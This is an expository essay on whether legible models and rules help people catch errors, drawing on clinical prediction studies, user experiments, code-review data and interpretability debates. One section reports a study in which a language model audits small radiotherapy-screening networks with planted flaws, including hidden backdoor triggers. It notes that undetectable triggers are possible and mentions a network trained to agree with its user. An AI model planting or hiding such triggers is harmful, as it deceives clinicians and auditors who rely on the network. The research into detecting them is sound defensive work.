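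Testing on held-out patients could not have exposed this fault, because they came from the same hospitals and had received the same care. Asthmatic patients did well in that group too, so a model scored better for rating them low-risk. The prediction would start to fail only when doctors acted on it and changed the care. No test on past patients includes that change, and Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to alter patients' treatment just to collect better data.

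By reading the rule, the researchers could compare it with what doctors know about asthma, which was not in the data. A reader who knew medicine could do this without special skill with models, because the rule was short and written in medical terms.

The researchers inferred, without finding the fault directly, that the neural network must have learned the same pattern, since it had trained on the same patients. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but decided not to use it because they couldn't tell what else might need repair. Caruana and colleagues give the example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive treatment and so appear to be at lower risk than they are.

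The neural network had been the most accurate model available. Caruana and colleagues measure accuracy as the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing would score 0.5. On one dataset the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up a weight for each feature, scored 0.77. On the 14,199 patients the network led by only about 0.02, in line with the near-tie Cooper and colleagues found. The project went ahead with logistic regression. Like the network, it had learned that asthma lowers risk, but the researchers could correct that by changing one weight.

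The learned rules revealed only part of the problem. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on the 14,199 patients. The model has a graph of risk for each of the 46 features and ten maps for pairs of features, and it sums their values to get a prediction. It scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care.

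Caruana returned to the case in 2017 in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (American Association for the Advancement of Science). The 1990s rule learner had produced no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so people reading its rules could not spot those patterns. Caruana believes the neural network had learned both. Reading the rules had therefore revealed one fault, but at least two similar ones went unnoticed for about two decades. A rule set can reveal only the patterns it contains, and another model trained on the same data may have learned more.

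### Fifteen clinicians and 126 rules

Somebody noticed the asthma rule. In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) developed a procedure for finding such rules. They trained a rule learner on 24,508 intensive-care cases, treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2008, to predict which patients would die in hospital. It produced 126 rules, each defining a group of patients by three to five measurements, such as age, heart rate and blood chemistry.

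Fifteen clinicians then rated every rule. For each rule, they saw the typical values of the group of patients it describes beside those of all patients, but not the actual death rates. They judged on a five-point scale whether belonging to the group raised or lowered the risk of death. Gennatas and colleagues ranked the rules by the clinicians' average rating and again by the actual death rate, and used the difference between the two ranks to measure disagreement. The clinicians' ratings generally agreed with the data.

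Some of the largest disagreements came from faults in the data. For example, patients with very low scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures responsiveness, died less often than clinicians expected. The database listed the lowest possible score for patients with a breathing tube, whose responsiveness nobody could assess. When Gennatas and colleagues separated the groups, 28% of low-scoring patients without a tube had died, compared with 19% of those with one.

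Another concerned a measure of how well the lungs pass oxygen into the blood, where a high value is a good sign. Some rules linked high values to a greater risk than clinicians expected. The value was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. The rules' cut-offs, about 337 and 342, were just above that average, so they excluded nearly everyone whose value had been missing. Most of the patients with a real measurement had a breathing tube. Among patients above the lower cut-off, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The cut-offs were indirectly identifying patients with breathing tubes, which the dataset did not record.

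Some disagreements came from clinicians' mistakes rather than problems in the data. Clinicians overestimated the danger to patients over 80 with no other serious problem, and underestimated the danger of high blood levels of urea or bilirubin. A disagreement shows that either the rule or the reader is mistaken, and finding out which takes further work.

Gennatas and colleagues then rebuilt the model without the most disputed rules. In a second version they kept these rules but penalised them more heavily, with similar results. Dropping the rules made predictions worse on held-out patients from the same database. But the model without them predicted deaths better than the full model on the same patients after the database's maintainers had recoded some of the measurements, and on new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. It also reached its best performance with about 400 training patients,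 compared with about 800 for the full model.

However, relying too much on the clinicians could make a model worse, as happened when it was restricted to the 53 rules on which they agreed most closely with the data. When Gennatas and colleagues trained and tested on the recoded data, the ratings did not improve efficiency, since nothing had changed between training and test. All the patients came from one hospital, so the study doesn't show what would happen elsewhere.

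Researchers often decide how much weight to give such ratings by trying several weights and keeping the one that does best on held-out cases. Gennatas and colleagues point out that this procedure will give the clinicians' ratings no weight if there are enough held-out cases and they share the faults of the training data. Someone who chose a model by accuracy alone would have kept the breathing-tube rules.

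### Auditing a network from its weights

In these cases, people read rules. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, asked whether a language model could read a neural network directly from the numbers that set the strength of its connections.

Their networks screened requests for radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. Each request had eight values, mostly dose limits and volumes. A four-rule protocol specified which requests needed a physicist's attention and which could go straight to automated planning. For instance, a request needed attention if it set a dose limit for the spinal cord below the lowest dose the patient's anatomy allowed. The main networks had 433 parameters, and the largest had 4,801.

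Nusrat and Nusrat planted flaws through the training data. For some networks, the training cases never triggered one rule without also triggering another, so the network could ignore the first and still get every case right. Others were trained on an outdated radiation-dose threshold for the spinal cord, off by 3 gray. A third group had a hidden trigger that sent requests naming a missing body structure to automated planning if the tumour target's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The study included 18 flawed networks and three healthy ones, plus two healthy networks from a pilot.

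Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the protocol and a network's weights as text, with no data and no way to run code. It had to judge whether the network followed the protocol, describe any deviation, and return the smallest set of weight changes that would fix it. Nusrat and Nusrat checked every claim and repair on about 420,000 requests. They also had the language model test some networks without seeing the weights, using at most 150 requests of its own design. Finally, they tested all the networks against the protocol written as code.

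| Networks | Reading the weights | Up to 150 test requests, no weights | Testing against the protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 with an ignored rule | 12 found | 4 found of 4 tried | 12 found |
| 3 with a shifted threshold | 3 found | 1 found of 1 tried | 3 found |
| 3 with a hidden trigger | 1 found | 1 found of 3 tried | 3 found |
| 3 healthy | 2 cleared, one of them only tentatively | 1 cleared of 1 tried | 0 to 3 errors each |

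The language model named the fault in 16 of 18 flawed networks from their weights alone. Without the weights, it predicted the same rule every time and got the direction of the error wrong, so its answers weren't just guesses from the protocol. But the flaws it found were simple. A network that ignores a rule tends to have weak connections to that rule's inputs, and a short calculation with no language model identified every such network. Another calculation found the three shifted thresholds. Nusrat and Nusrat chose both calculations knowing which flaws they were looking for, while the language model was not told which kind to expect.

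It repaired all 16 networks, changing a median of three parameters. So an owner can sometimes correct a small network without retraining it, much as one would edit a line of code. But several repairs used very large weights and failed when the network ran in the lower-precision arithmetic often used for speed. In most of those cases, the network sent every request to automated planning, including the ones a physicist needed to see.

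The language model cleared only two of the five healthy networks in the normal way. It cleared a third only when told to answer at once, and called that verdict tentative. In the fourth it reported a fault that did not exist, and its repair made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. It never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this the most important result for clinical approval, because an auditor that can't reliably confirm that a model has no fault can't clear it for use. Most of the interruptions from the interface's safety filter came during these audits, which may have made the results worse.

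The language model also overlooked a flaw that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, the four flawed pilot networks sent it to automated planning about a quarter of the time, and none of the model's reports mentioned this.

Reading weights in this way probably wouldn't work on networks in clinical use, which can have millions of parameters. Each weight takes about ten characters to print. Nusrat and Nusrat also cite an earlier experiment in which a language model failed to tell which of two 270-million-parameter networks had been trained to agree with its user. They add that an attacker can build a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal.

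### Where the specification comes from

Testing all 21 networks against the protocol took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. On about 400,000 requests, each network with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold made at least 10,523 errors, each network with a trigger made between 354 and 473, and each healthy network made at most three. Reading the weights took minutes to tens of minutes and missed two of the three triggers.

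An explicit specification may therefore matter more for catching mistakes than an explicit model. Tests caught all 18 faults planted in networks that nobody had read, because somebody had written down what the networks should do. In the pneumonia project, people could read the rules but had no specification to check them against, and they did not notice the patterns for chest pain and heart disease.

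Testing could still miss a rarer fault. If the trigger had covered a range of volumes a hundred times narrower, the same requests would have produced about four errors, hardly more than a healthy network makes. Nusrat and Nusrat expect formal verification to do better on networks this small, though they didn't try it.

As with the bar task, though, a complete specification could already perform the task, and Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that a few lines of code would screen their requests exactly. For a task such as judging who will survive pneumonia, the available specification is always incomplete.

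Partial specifications can still be useful. One such specification is that a history of asthma must never lower a patient's predicted risk. The pneumonia researchers could have tested their neural network for this without inspecting its weights, by switching the asthma entry on and off for each patient and comparing the two predictions. The test would be imperfect, because the network might also recognise asthmatic patients by their wheezing, another of the 46 features. But the researchers had no reason to think of such a test until the rule learner produced a rule that asthma lowers risk. Once someone has read a rule and objected to it, the objection can become a requirement for any model trained on the same data, readable or not.

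The clinicians' ratings could serve the same purpose. For each rating, a clinician judged whether a group of patients was at higher or lower risk than average, and a hospital could compare any model's predictions for that group with the rating. Each clinician took about 41 minutes on average to make the 126 ratings. Since the clinicians were sometimes wrong, a conflict between a rating and a model would be a reason to investigate the model but not enough to reject it.

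## How well do people find mistakes in rules they are given to read?

Seeing a model's workings can make people better at predicting its output and worse at noticing its mistakes. Researchers found this by separately measuring how well people predict a model's output, spot its errors and know when to overrule it. People who argue for readable rules usually treat these as one skill. They would expect someone who understands `keep_leftmost` to be able to say what it will draw for a new grid. If the puzzle is about height, they would also expect that person to notice that the program fails when the tallest bar stands on the right, and to know when to reject its answer.

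The researchers who caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia project could compare it with medical knowledge, but most people in the experiments had less relevant knowledge to use.

### Pricing apartments with the model in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds the results.

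Some participants had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight. Half of each group saw the weights, and the other half saw only the predicted price. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, so the groups differed only in how much of the model they saw. A fifth group had no model.

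In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve new ones. For each new apartment, those with a model guessed its prediction, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were clearly the best at guessing its predictions.

Seeing the two-feature model's weights didn't help people decide when to trust it. On the ten ordinary apartments, their estimates differed from the model's price by as much as those of people who had the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. Most of these differences were mistakes, because on average participants would have done better by copying the model. People who saw the two-feature weights reported slightly more confidence in the model.

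The last two apartments tested whether people could spot errors. Both models added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. The researchers made up one of the apartments, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model added $700,000 for its two extra bathrooms, almost as much as it added for the entire floor area at $1,000 per square foot. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. For the other apartment, a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the weights made worse estimates than people who didn't, and people with no model made the best estimates.

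So the people least likely to correct the error had its cause displayed on their screens. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to a tenth, gave much the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that seeing the weights caused information overload, so people missed the apartment's odd layout. They also suspect an anchoring effect, in which a number already in view pulls later estimates toward it. People who could see the weights accurately guessed the model's inflated price, and that guess was in front of them when they gave their own estimate. People who couldn't see the weights seem to have assumed that the model accounted for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower price for the model and had that lower number in view.

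The researchers arrived at this account after a third experiment, which measured how far people move their own estimates toward a model's. In it, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they knew there would be a model, then saw the model and revised their estimates. Seeing the weights no longer made a detectable difference on the odd apartments. The researchers then tested the account in a fourth experiment, in which 800 people skipped the step of guessing the model's prediction, to remove that anchor. Half of them also saw a warning that certain apartments had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than those who didn't, as before, but with it there was no significant difference between the two groups.

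The fourth experiment supports the overload account better than the anchoring one, because the harm persisted without the anchor. But the warning would be hard to copy elsewhere, because it named the features that caused the model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a separate model to flag unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

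The researchers used the weights to design the odd apartments. They could easily see that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they note that this would have been harder to find with a black box. They were looking for apartments the model would misprice, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another. The experiments are therefore evidence against showing people a rule while they judge individual cases, but not against having someone audit the rule beforehand. The researchers tested only laypeople, with one kind of model and one kind of decision, and they say that data scientists or experts in a field might behave differently.

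### What slows a reader down

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied decision sets, which are lists of if-then lines and so are closer to a program than a linear regression is. They wrote the lists by hand to control what made each one complicated. The lists described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew.

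Participants answered three kinds of question. They chose a recommendation that fitted the rules, checked whether a given recommendation fitted them, or said whether the verdict on a recommendation would change if one fact about the alien changed. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed 367. Most of the others had failed the practice questions, many because they were rushing to get paid, so the results come from people who were willing and able to follow simple rules.

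| Change to the rules | Effect on time, medicines | Effect on time, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line (lists had 2 to 10) | +1.2 seconds | +1.0 seconds |
| One more item in each line's conclusion (2 to 5) | +2.4 seconds | +1.6 seconds |
| One more intermediate concept (1 to 5) | +6.0 seconds | +5.9 seconds |
| Writing concepts out in full inside the lines, not naming them separately | −13.0 seconds | −7.9 seconds |
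| Each condition appears in one more line (2 to 5) | +1.9 seconds | +0.9 seconds |

An intermediate concept is a combination of conditions that the rules use more than once. For example, a list might define "bleak" as "windy or raining" and then use "bleak" in later lines. At these rates, going from one concept to five would add about 24 seconds to the time it takes to answer, while going from two lines to ten would add about 9 seconds. Repeating conditions had no statistically significant effect. Longer lists and longer conclusions had significant effects in only one of the two settings.

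In the study by Lage and colleagues, participants answered faster when a concept was written out in each line than when it was named and defined separately, perhaps because separate definitions made the list harder to scan. Lage and colleagues had expected names to help, as programmers usually do. For example, `keep_tallest` is easier to read because `find_bars` hides the code that finds the bars.

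None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy came first and speed second, and they seem to have dealt with harder rules by taking longer. Reviewers with a fixed amount of time might make more mistakes instead, but the experiments didn't test that.

The type of question did affect accuracy. People made more mistakes when they had to say whether changing one fact would change the verdict, and in most of the experiments this question took them over ten seconds longer than choosing a recommendation. Someone looking for faults constantly has to ask this kind of question, such as what `keep_tallest` does when two bars tie. A person who can follow a rule through one case may not be able to answer such questions.

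### Rules that people can learn from

In 1988 the British AI researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, summarise them as follows:

- *Weak* learning improves a system's performance with data, without any explanation.
- *Strong* learning also produces what the system learned in symbols that people can interpret.
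- *Ultra-strong* learning produces explanations that make people measurably better at new cases than they would be from studying examples alone.

By Michie's standard, a direct predictor is a weak learner and a system that writes legible programs is a strong one. Nobody can tell from the programs alone whether the system is ultra-strong, because that depends on how people perform after reading them. Even this top grade doesn't quite measure the ability the safety argument needs, since a person might learn to apply a rule perfectly and never notice that it is wrong.

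Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) showed in *Ultra-strong machine learning* that a system could reach the top grade. The system, Metagol, learns logic programs, which are lists of statements about how things are related. Participants couldn't work out a relational concept from examples, but they applied it correctly once they had the definition Metagol had learned. In another experiment, how well people understood a program depended on how complex it was and on whether it contained concepts with meaningless labels. Rule-writing systems that invent their own helper routines may produce such labels unless something gives the routines sensible names.

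Other learned rules have made people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding either a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The disguise kept people from using what they already knew about noughts and crosses.

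A program called MIPlain learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The rules count "pairs", lines in which a player holds two places and the third is free. To win in two moves, a player makes a move that gives them two pairs and leaves the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one. To win in three, the player makes exactly one pair, chosen so that the two-move rule applies after the opponent is forced to block it.

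Ai, Muggleton and colleagues gave people a test, had them practise on nine game positions with the right answers shown, and then gave them a second test. Half also received explanations of the learned rules in words and pictures during practice. The researchers compared 58 people whose first scores were near the average, 29 with explanations and 29 without. The explanations made no difference to winning in one move. People with explanations did better than the others at winning in two moves, but their scores for winning in three moves fell after they studied the rule.

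To account for this, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues propose a *cognitive window* with two limits. The rule must be small enough for the reader to take in, or the explanation does harm. Applying it must also take less mental work than solving the problem from the basic rules of the game, or the explanation gives no benefit. They estimate the mental work by tracing the program and adding up the size of everything it has to handle.

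The one-move rule breaks the second limit because it only says to make a winning move, which players would look for anyway. The three-move rule breaks the first limit because it has seven clauses when written out in full, while participants' descriptions of their own strategies suggested that they could handle about two, or four in a small group of students. No participant described the three-move strategy well. The researchers thought that people had learned part of the rule, and that this was worse than learning none of it.

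The size of the window comes from the same trial whose results it is used to explain, so it needs testing on other people and other rules. The evidence that explanations help is also weak. In earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, they had no consistent effect on university students, school pupils or Mechanical Turk workers. The student trial of the Island Game ended with only two people in one group.

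Experts had to prepare the templates for those explanations by hand. The 2025 study by Ai, Langer and colleagues tested whether language models could do that work. Participants had to find the faulty part of an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible locations in half, so either result rules out one half. A program-learning system produced this strategy as code, and language models turned the code into plain English. People then checked the highest-rated versions and chose ones without technical errors.

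The researchers recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. Of these, 40 studied examples alone, 62 also got the explanations written by language models, and 42 got short ones written by experts. All three groups then took tests on circuits, blocked water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list, three tasks that the same strategy solves. The groups' scores didn't differ significantly on any task.

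In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had done well on their first problem, the short expert explanations improved performance on circuits by about one standard deviation over practice alone, but the language models' explanations did not. Ai, Langer and colleagues suspect that the models' explanations were too long and detailed for a task that people could nearly work out for themselves.

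Language models acting as judges had rated such explanations above the hand-made templates that had helped people in earlier studies. Some of the highest-rated explanations for one task ignored the structure of the circuit, which is a critical error. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better explanations, but the study is a reason to test explanations on people instead of relying on another model's ratings.

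### What does a reader compare a rule against?

To see that a rule is wrong, a reader needs some idea of what it should do. With ARC puzzles, readers have only the demonstrations and whatever rule they inferred from them. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied the mistakes people make when inferring these rules, using answers from more than 1,700 people to the 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1.

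They first removed probable slips, such as a grid with one or two wrong cells. For each remaining wrong grid, they gave a language model a correct program for the puzzle, and it proposed changes to a few lines that might make the program produce the person's answer. A computer ran every altered program and kept those that produced that answer. These programs reproduced the answers in 49% of the 7,402 wrong attempts.

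In one puzzle, the solver must colour every shape blue except the odd one out, which should be red. The most common wrong answer matched a program that made the rightmost shape red. That rule fits the first two demonstrations but fails the third. It is much like `keep_leftmost`, but `keep_leftmost` fits all three of its demonstrations.

The programs that matched people's errors were also shorter than the correct ones, by 19% on average for the puzzles with human-written solutions. The method can only shorten programs, so LeGris and colleagues also ran it on correct answers for comparison, and those programs became 5% shorter. In 45% of the wrong attempts they could model, the program did the right kind of thing but relied on the wrong property, such as position instead of rarity. They conclude that people often settle for a simpler rule that seems good enough.

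Many people apparently don't mentally check a rule against every demonstration. Only 1.7% of the modelled attempts matched a program that reproduced all the demonstrations, so a Python interpreter would have rejected about 98% of these rules. About 21% matched a program that reproduced some demonstrations, and the rest matched programs that reproduced none. Among the partial fits, programs that reproduced only the first demonstration or first few were more than twice as common as those that reproduced only the last ones. This may be because people stop checking early, or because puzzle designers put the simpler examples first.

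Nobody in this study reviewed a rule, so any conclusion about reviewers is an inference. A reader who has settled on "the rightmost shape" will probably approve a program that uses the same rule, and may find the correct program needlessly complicated. Readers are more likely to approve a wrong rule if the machine makes the same mistakes they do. LeGris and colleagues applied their method to two language models, and the models' errors also tended to match simplified rules that relied on the wrong property.

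But people and the models tended to fail on different puzzles. People's success rates correlated with each model's at only 0.30 to 0.34, while the models' rates correlated with one another at 0.49 to 0.82. So a person may be a better check on a model's rule than a second model, if the person works out the rule independently before reading the program. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment gives some support for that order, since seeing the weights did no harm to people who had made their own estimates first.

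### Reviewing code at work

Software teams already read machine-written rules every day. When a programmer proposes a change, called a pull request, a colleague reads it before it joins the main program. Some recent studies of these reviews show how much people review, but not what share of the faults they find.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers at a company that had set out to double their output. As AI came to write about 90% of pull requests, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of human reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

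The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three reviews a month, while approvals without any comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra reviewing therefore left no written comments, though this doesn't prove that people read less closely, since a silent approval can follow a careful reading. The company kept up by letting work bypass human reviewers, not by having them review faster.

Two findings point the other way. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to acceptance than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. Reversals of earlier changes also rose less than changes as a whole, by a factor of 1.4 per developer against 1.8. That is mildly reassuring, but a team can only reverse a change after somebody has noticed a problem with it.

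*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People typically reviewed a smaller share of pull requests with traces of AI use than of those without, with a median gap of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it may have come from a few prolific people rather than from AI-written code as such. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of change. Code with no trace of AI started with more comments than AI-written code but ended up with about as few.

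Reviewers also increasingly use AI to understand code. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or to guide their review, and interviews suggested that the volume of work had pushed some of them to do so. These reviewers judge a change partly from an AI's description of it, which may be wrong even when the code is right. Many developers seem aware of this, as 89% said they check whether AI comments on the changes they review are valid.

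## At what point is an explicit rule too complex to read?

Most of the rules in the experiments on readers had ten lines or fewer, while the programs that software teams review can have many thousands. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton distinguishes two things people may mean when they call a rule readable. He calls a model *simulatable* if a person can work through every step from input to output in a reasonable time, and *decomposable* if each of its parts has a meaning someone can state, such as "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150".

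Any kind of model can grow too large for a person to simulate. Lipton thinks people's capacity varies too little to change this, so a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Following one case is often much easier than surveying the whole rule, though. A decision tree may have thousands of branches, but each case follows only one path, which might involve a dozen questions.

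### 6,200 rules for configuring computers

XCON, first called R1, was one of the best-known rule-based programs of the 1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used it to check orders for its VAX computers. The program worked out which parts an order lacked, then drew diagrams of how the 90 or so components fitted together, as its creator, McDermott, explains in *The Formative Years*. It had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95–98% accuracy, according to a university teaching page, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

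*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. The program still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and DEC developed a new rule language, RIME, for its successor.

A person could read any one of XCON's rules. Each had the form "if the order so far looks like this, do that", and the rules built up the finished order in a shared working memory. Whether a rule applied depended on what other rules had already written there, so editing one rule could change what others did even though their text stayed the same. With 6,200 rules, there were about 19 million pairs that might affect each other.

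Language models can write code much faster than DEC's staff wrote rules. In July 2026 they ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, writing over half a million lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. To keep up, the engineer would have had to read about 95 lines a minute for eight hours a day. Testers can check a port by running it and the older program on the same inputs, but a rule for a new task has no older program to compare with.

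### Short, legible and correct

One might hope that shorter rules are easier to read. A 2025 competition for the shortest Python programs that solve ARC tasks showed that this fails when people shorten the text itself, because the winning tricks made the code unreadable. Descriptive names go first, since the computer doesn't need them. Here is `keep_tallest` again, with a compressed program for the same puzzle:

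```
def keep_tallest(grid):
    bar = max(find_bars(grid), key=height)
    return draw_only(bar, grid)

p=lambda g:[[c*(c==next(filter(None,sum(g,[]))))for c in r]for r in g]
```

The second program is 70 characters long and uses no helper routines. It scans the cells row by row from the top, finds the first one that isn't black, and keeps only cells of that colour. In every grid of the puzzle, the bars stand on the bottom row, so the first non-black cell belongs to the tallest bar. The program's output therefore matches `keep_tallest` on all three demonstrations and on the new input.

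The compressed program never mentions bars or height. A reader who works out what it does must still work out why that amounts to keeping the tallest bar, and when it doesn't. If a short bar hung from the top edge, the program would keep that bar, while `keep_tallest` would still keep the tallest.

Replacing `sum(g,[])`, the whole grid, with `g[-1]`, its bottom row, makes the program keep the leftmost bar. It still reproduces every demonstration and is four characters shorter, so a contest that tested only the demonstrations would rank it higher. If the puzzle is about height, the shorter program is wrong, and so is `keep_leftmost`, which is as easy to read as `keep_tallest`.

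### Do the names carry the meaning?

The compressed program works as well as `keep_tallest`, even though it has no names. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, builds a general argument on this in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*. His example is a diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which wets the sidewalk, and a wet sidewalk is slippery. People find this model easy to understand, but its mathematics doesn't use the words. The same diagram with other labels could describe how the season affects somebody's sleep, and with random strings for labels it would mean nothing to a reader.

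Wentworth takes interpreting a model to mean finding out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. A node labelled "tree" might not track trees, and checking whether it does is the same problem as checking whether a neuron in a network responds to trees. He adds that the neural network at least has no labels to mislead anyone. Models learned at a large scale would lose the apparent advantage of labels anyway, since nobody is going to name a billion nodes.

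The label on the coma scores in Gennatas and colleagues' intensive-care data misled readers in this way, because the lowest score often meant only that a patient had a breathing tube.

The argument is weaker for a program that solves a grid puzzle. If someone renamed `height` to `f7`, a reader could still open the routine and see that it counts the cells in a bar. Every step reduces to operations on cells, and a cell doesn't stand for anything outside the grid. When variables describe patients or machine parts, a reader can't tell from the code whether the recorded values are what their names suggest.

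One commenter on Wentworth's post thinks its title is too strong. The commenter says a probabilistic program with 5 unlabelled parameters is obviously easier to interpret than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same task, but that nobody can interpret either if the program needs a trillion and the network a quadrillion. The commenter expects systems with general intelligence to be about that large, whichever method people use.

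Another commenter argues that structure helps even without labels. If researchers found that a neural network was performing a known method of inference over a huge web of probabilities, they would count it as great progress, even if the web remained obscure. Anyone who builds a system that way knows its inference method from the start. A researcher in probabilistic programming makes a related point with three large models that no individual fully understands: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan software and the epidemic simulator GLEAMviz. People can still inspect and use them far more easily than a trained network. But people designed and named the parts of these models, and the researcher concedes that automatic program-writing is only beginning to reproduce that skill.

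In one exchange, both sides agreed that a learned probabilistic model differs from a neural network mostly in degree, though one wasn't sure the difference was large enough to matter. A smaller model with known structure leaves less to interpret. That helps a great deal if the model is a twenty-line program, but perhaps very little if it runs to twenty million lines.

### Does the difficulty come from the subject?

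1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer, argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that neural networks are hard to interpret because of what they have learned. Networks trained on images learn detectors for lines, then curves, eyes and faces. Human text covers everything people can talk about, including things that don't exist, so a model that predicts it well must contain something like an understanding of the whole world. 1a3orn predicts that any model that matched GPT-4 at predicting text would be very hard to interpret at first, whatever its parts were made of.

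1a3orn also argues that an easier alternative probably doesn't exist. Every generally intelligent system we know of, in nature or in computing, uses many simple connected units, and such networks quickly overtook language and vision software that engineers had spent decades writing. Among these systems, 1a3orn considers the matrices of today's networks the easiest to study, because their operations run in step and anyone can copy the numbers. The essay admits that this isn't proof, and that the lack of an easier alternative doesn't make the matrices easier to understand.

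Nobody has built a readable system as capable as GPT-4, so the prediction remains untested. One reply to it is a thought experiment in which skilled programmers write a version of ChatGPT by hand in Python. The program has a chess engine, an algebra package, and a list of facts that includes where penguins live. If someone changed that fact from Antarctica to Canada, penguins would appear in its poems about Canada. Such a program would be enormous, but a person could find the part they needed and read only that.

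This reply separates how much a system knows from how tangled its knowledge is. 1a3orn's argument makes a large amount of knowledge unavoidable, but it gives less reason to expect that knowledge to be tangled. XCON suggests that tangling is also hard to control, even when people write every rule and the rules cover only the assembly of computers.

### Where small rules are enough

If the subject determines the difficulty, some subjects should need only small rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that many do. She says that on structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of patients' ages and test results, simple classifiers (including logistic regression and decision lists) often do about as well as complex ones (including deep neural networks and boosted decision trees). She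 recognises that deep learning has made major gains in computer vision.

Her main example is predicting whether a person will be arrested again within two years. A learning algorithm called CORELS produced a list of three rules. It predicts arrest for:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had about the same rates of true and false positives as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts that needs more than 130 pieces of information per person. Rudin points out that typing errors become likely with so many entries. At an error rate of 1% per entry, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake.

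However, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it. The case shows that a long questionnaire and a secret formula predicted no better than three rules. It doesn't compare a simple learned model with a complex one.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares models that predict loan defaults from credit histories supplied by the company FICO. Seven models, including a random forest, boosted trees and an eight-layer neural network, were right 70% to 74% of the time. A decision tree with seven leaves, which took 8.1 seconds to find, was right about 72% of the time.

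To find such rules, Rudin minimises the share of training cases that a rule gets wrong plus a penalty, λ, for each condition in the rule. With λ at 0.01, a new condition must correct at least 1% of the training cases to be worth adding. Penalising conditions is better than penalising characters because it shortens a rule by removing conditions, not by shortening names.

Her explanation for why small rules exist starts from the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many datasets allow a large number of very different models that are about equally accurate. If every complex model has a simple one that behaves much like it, a large and varied set of good models probably contains some simple ones.

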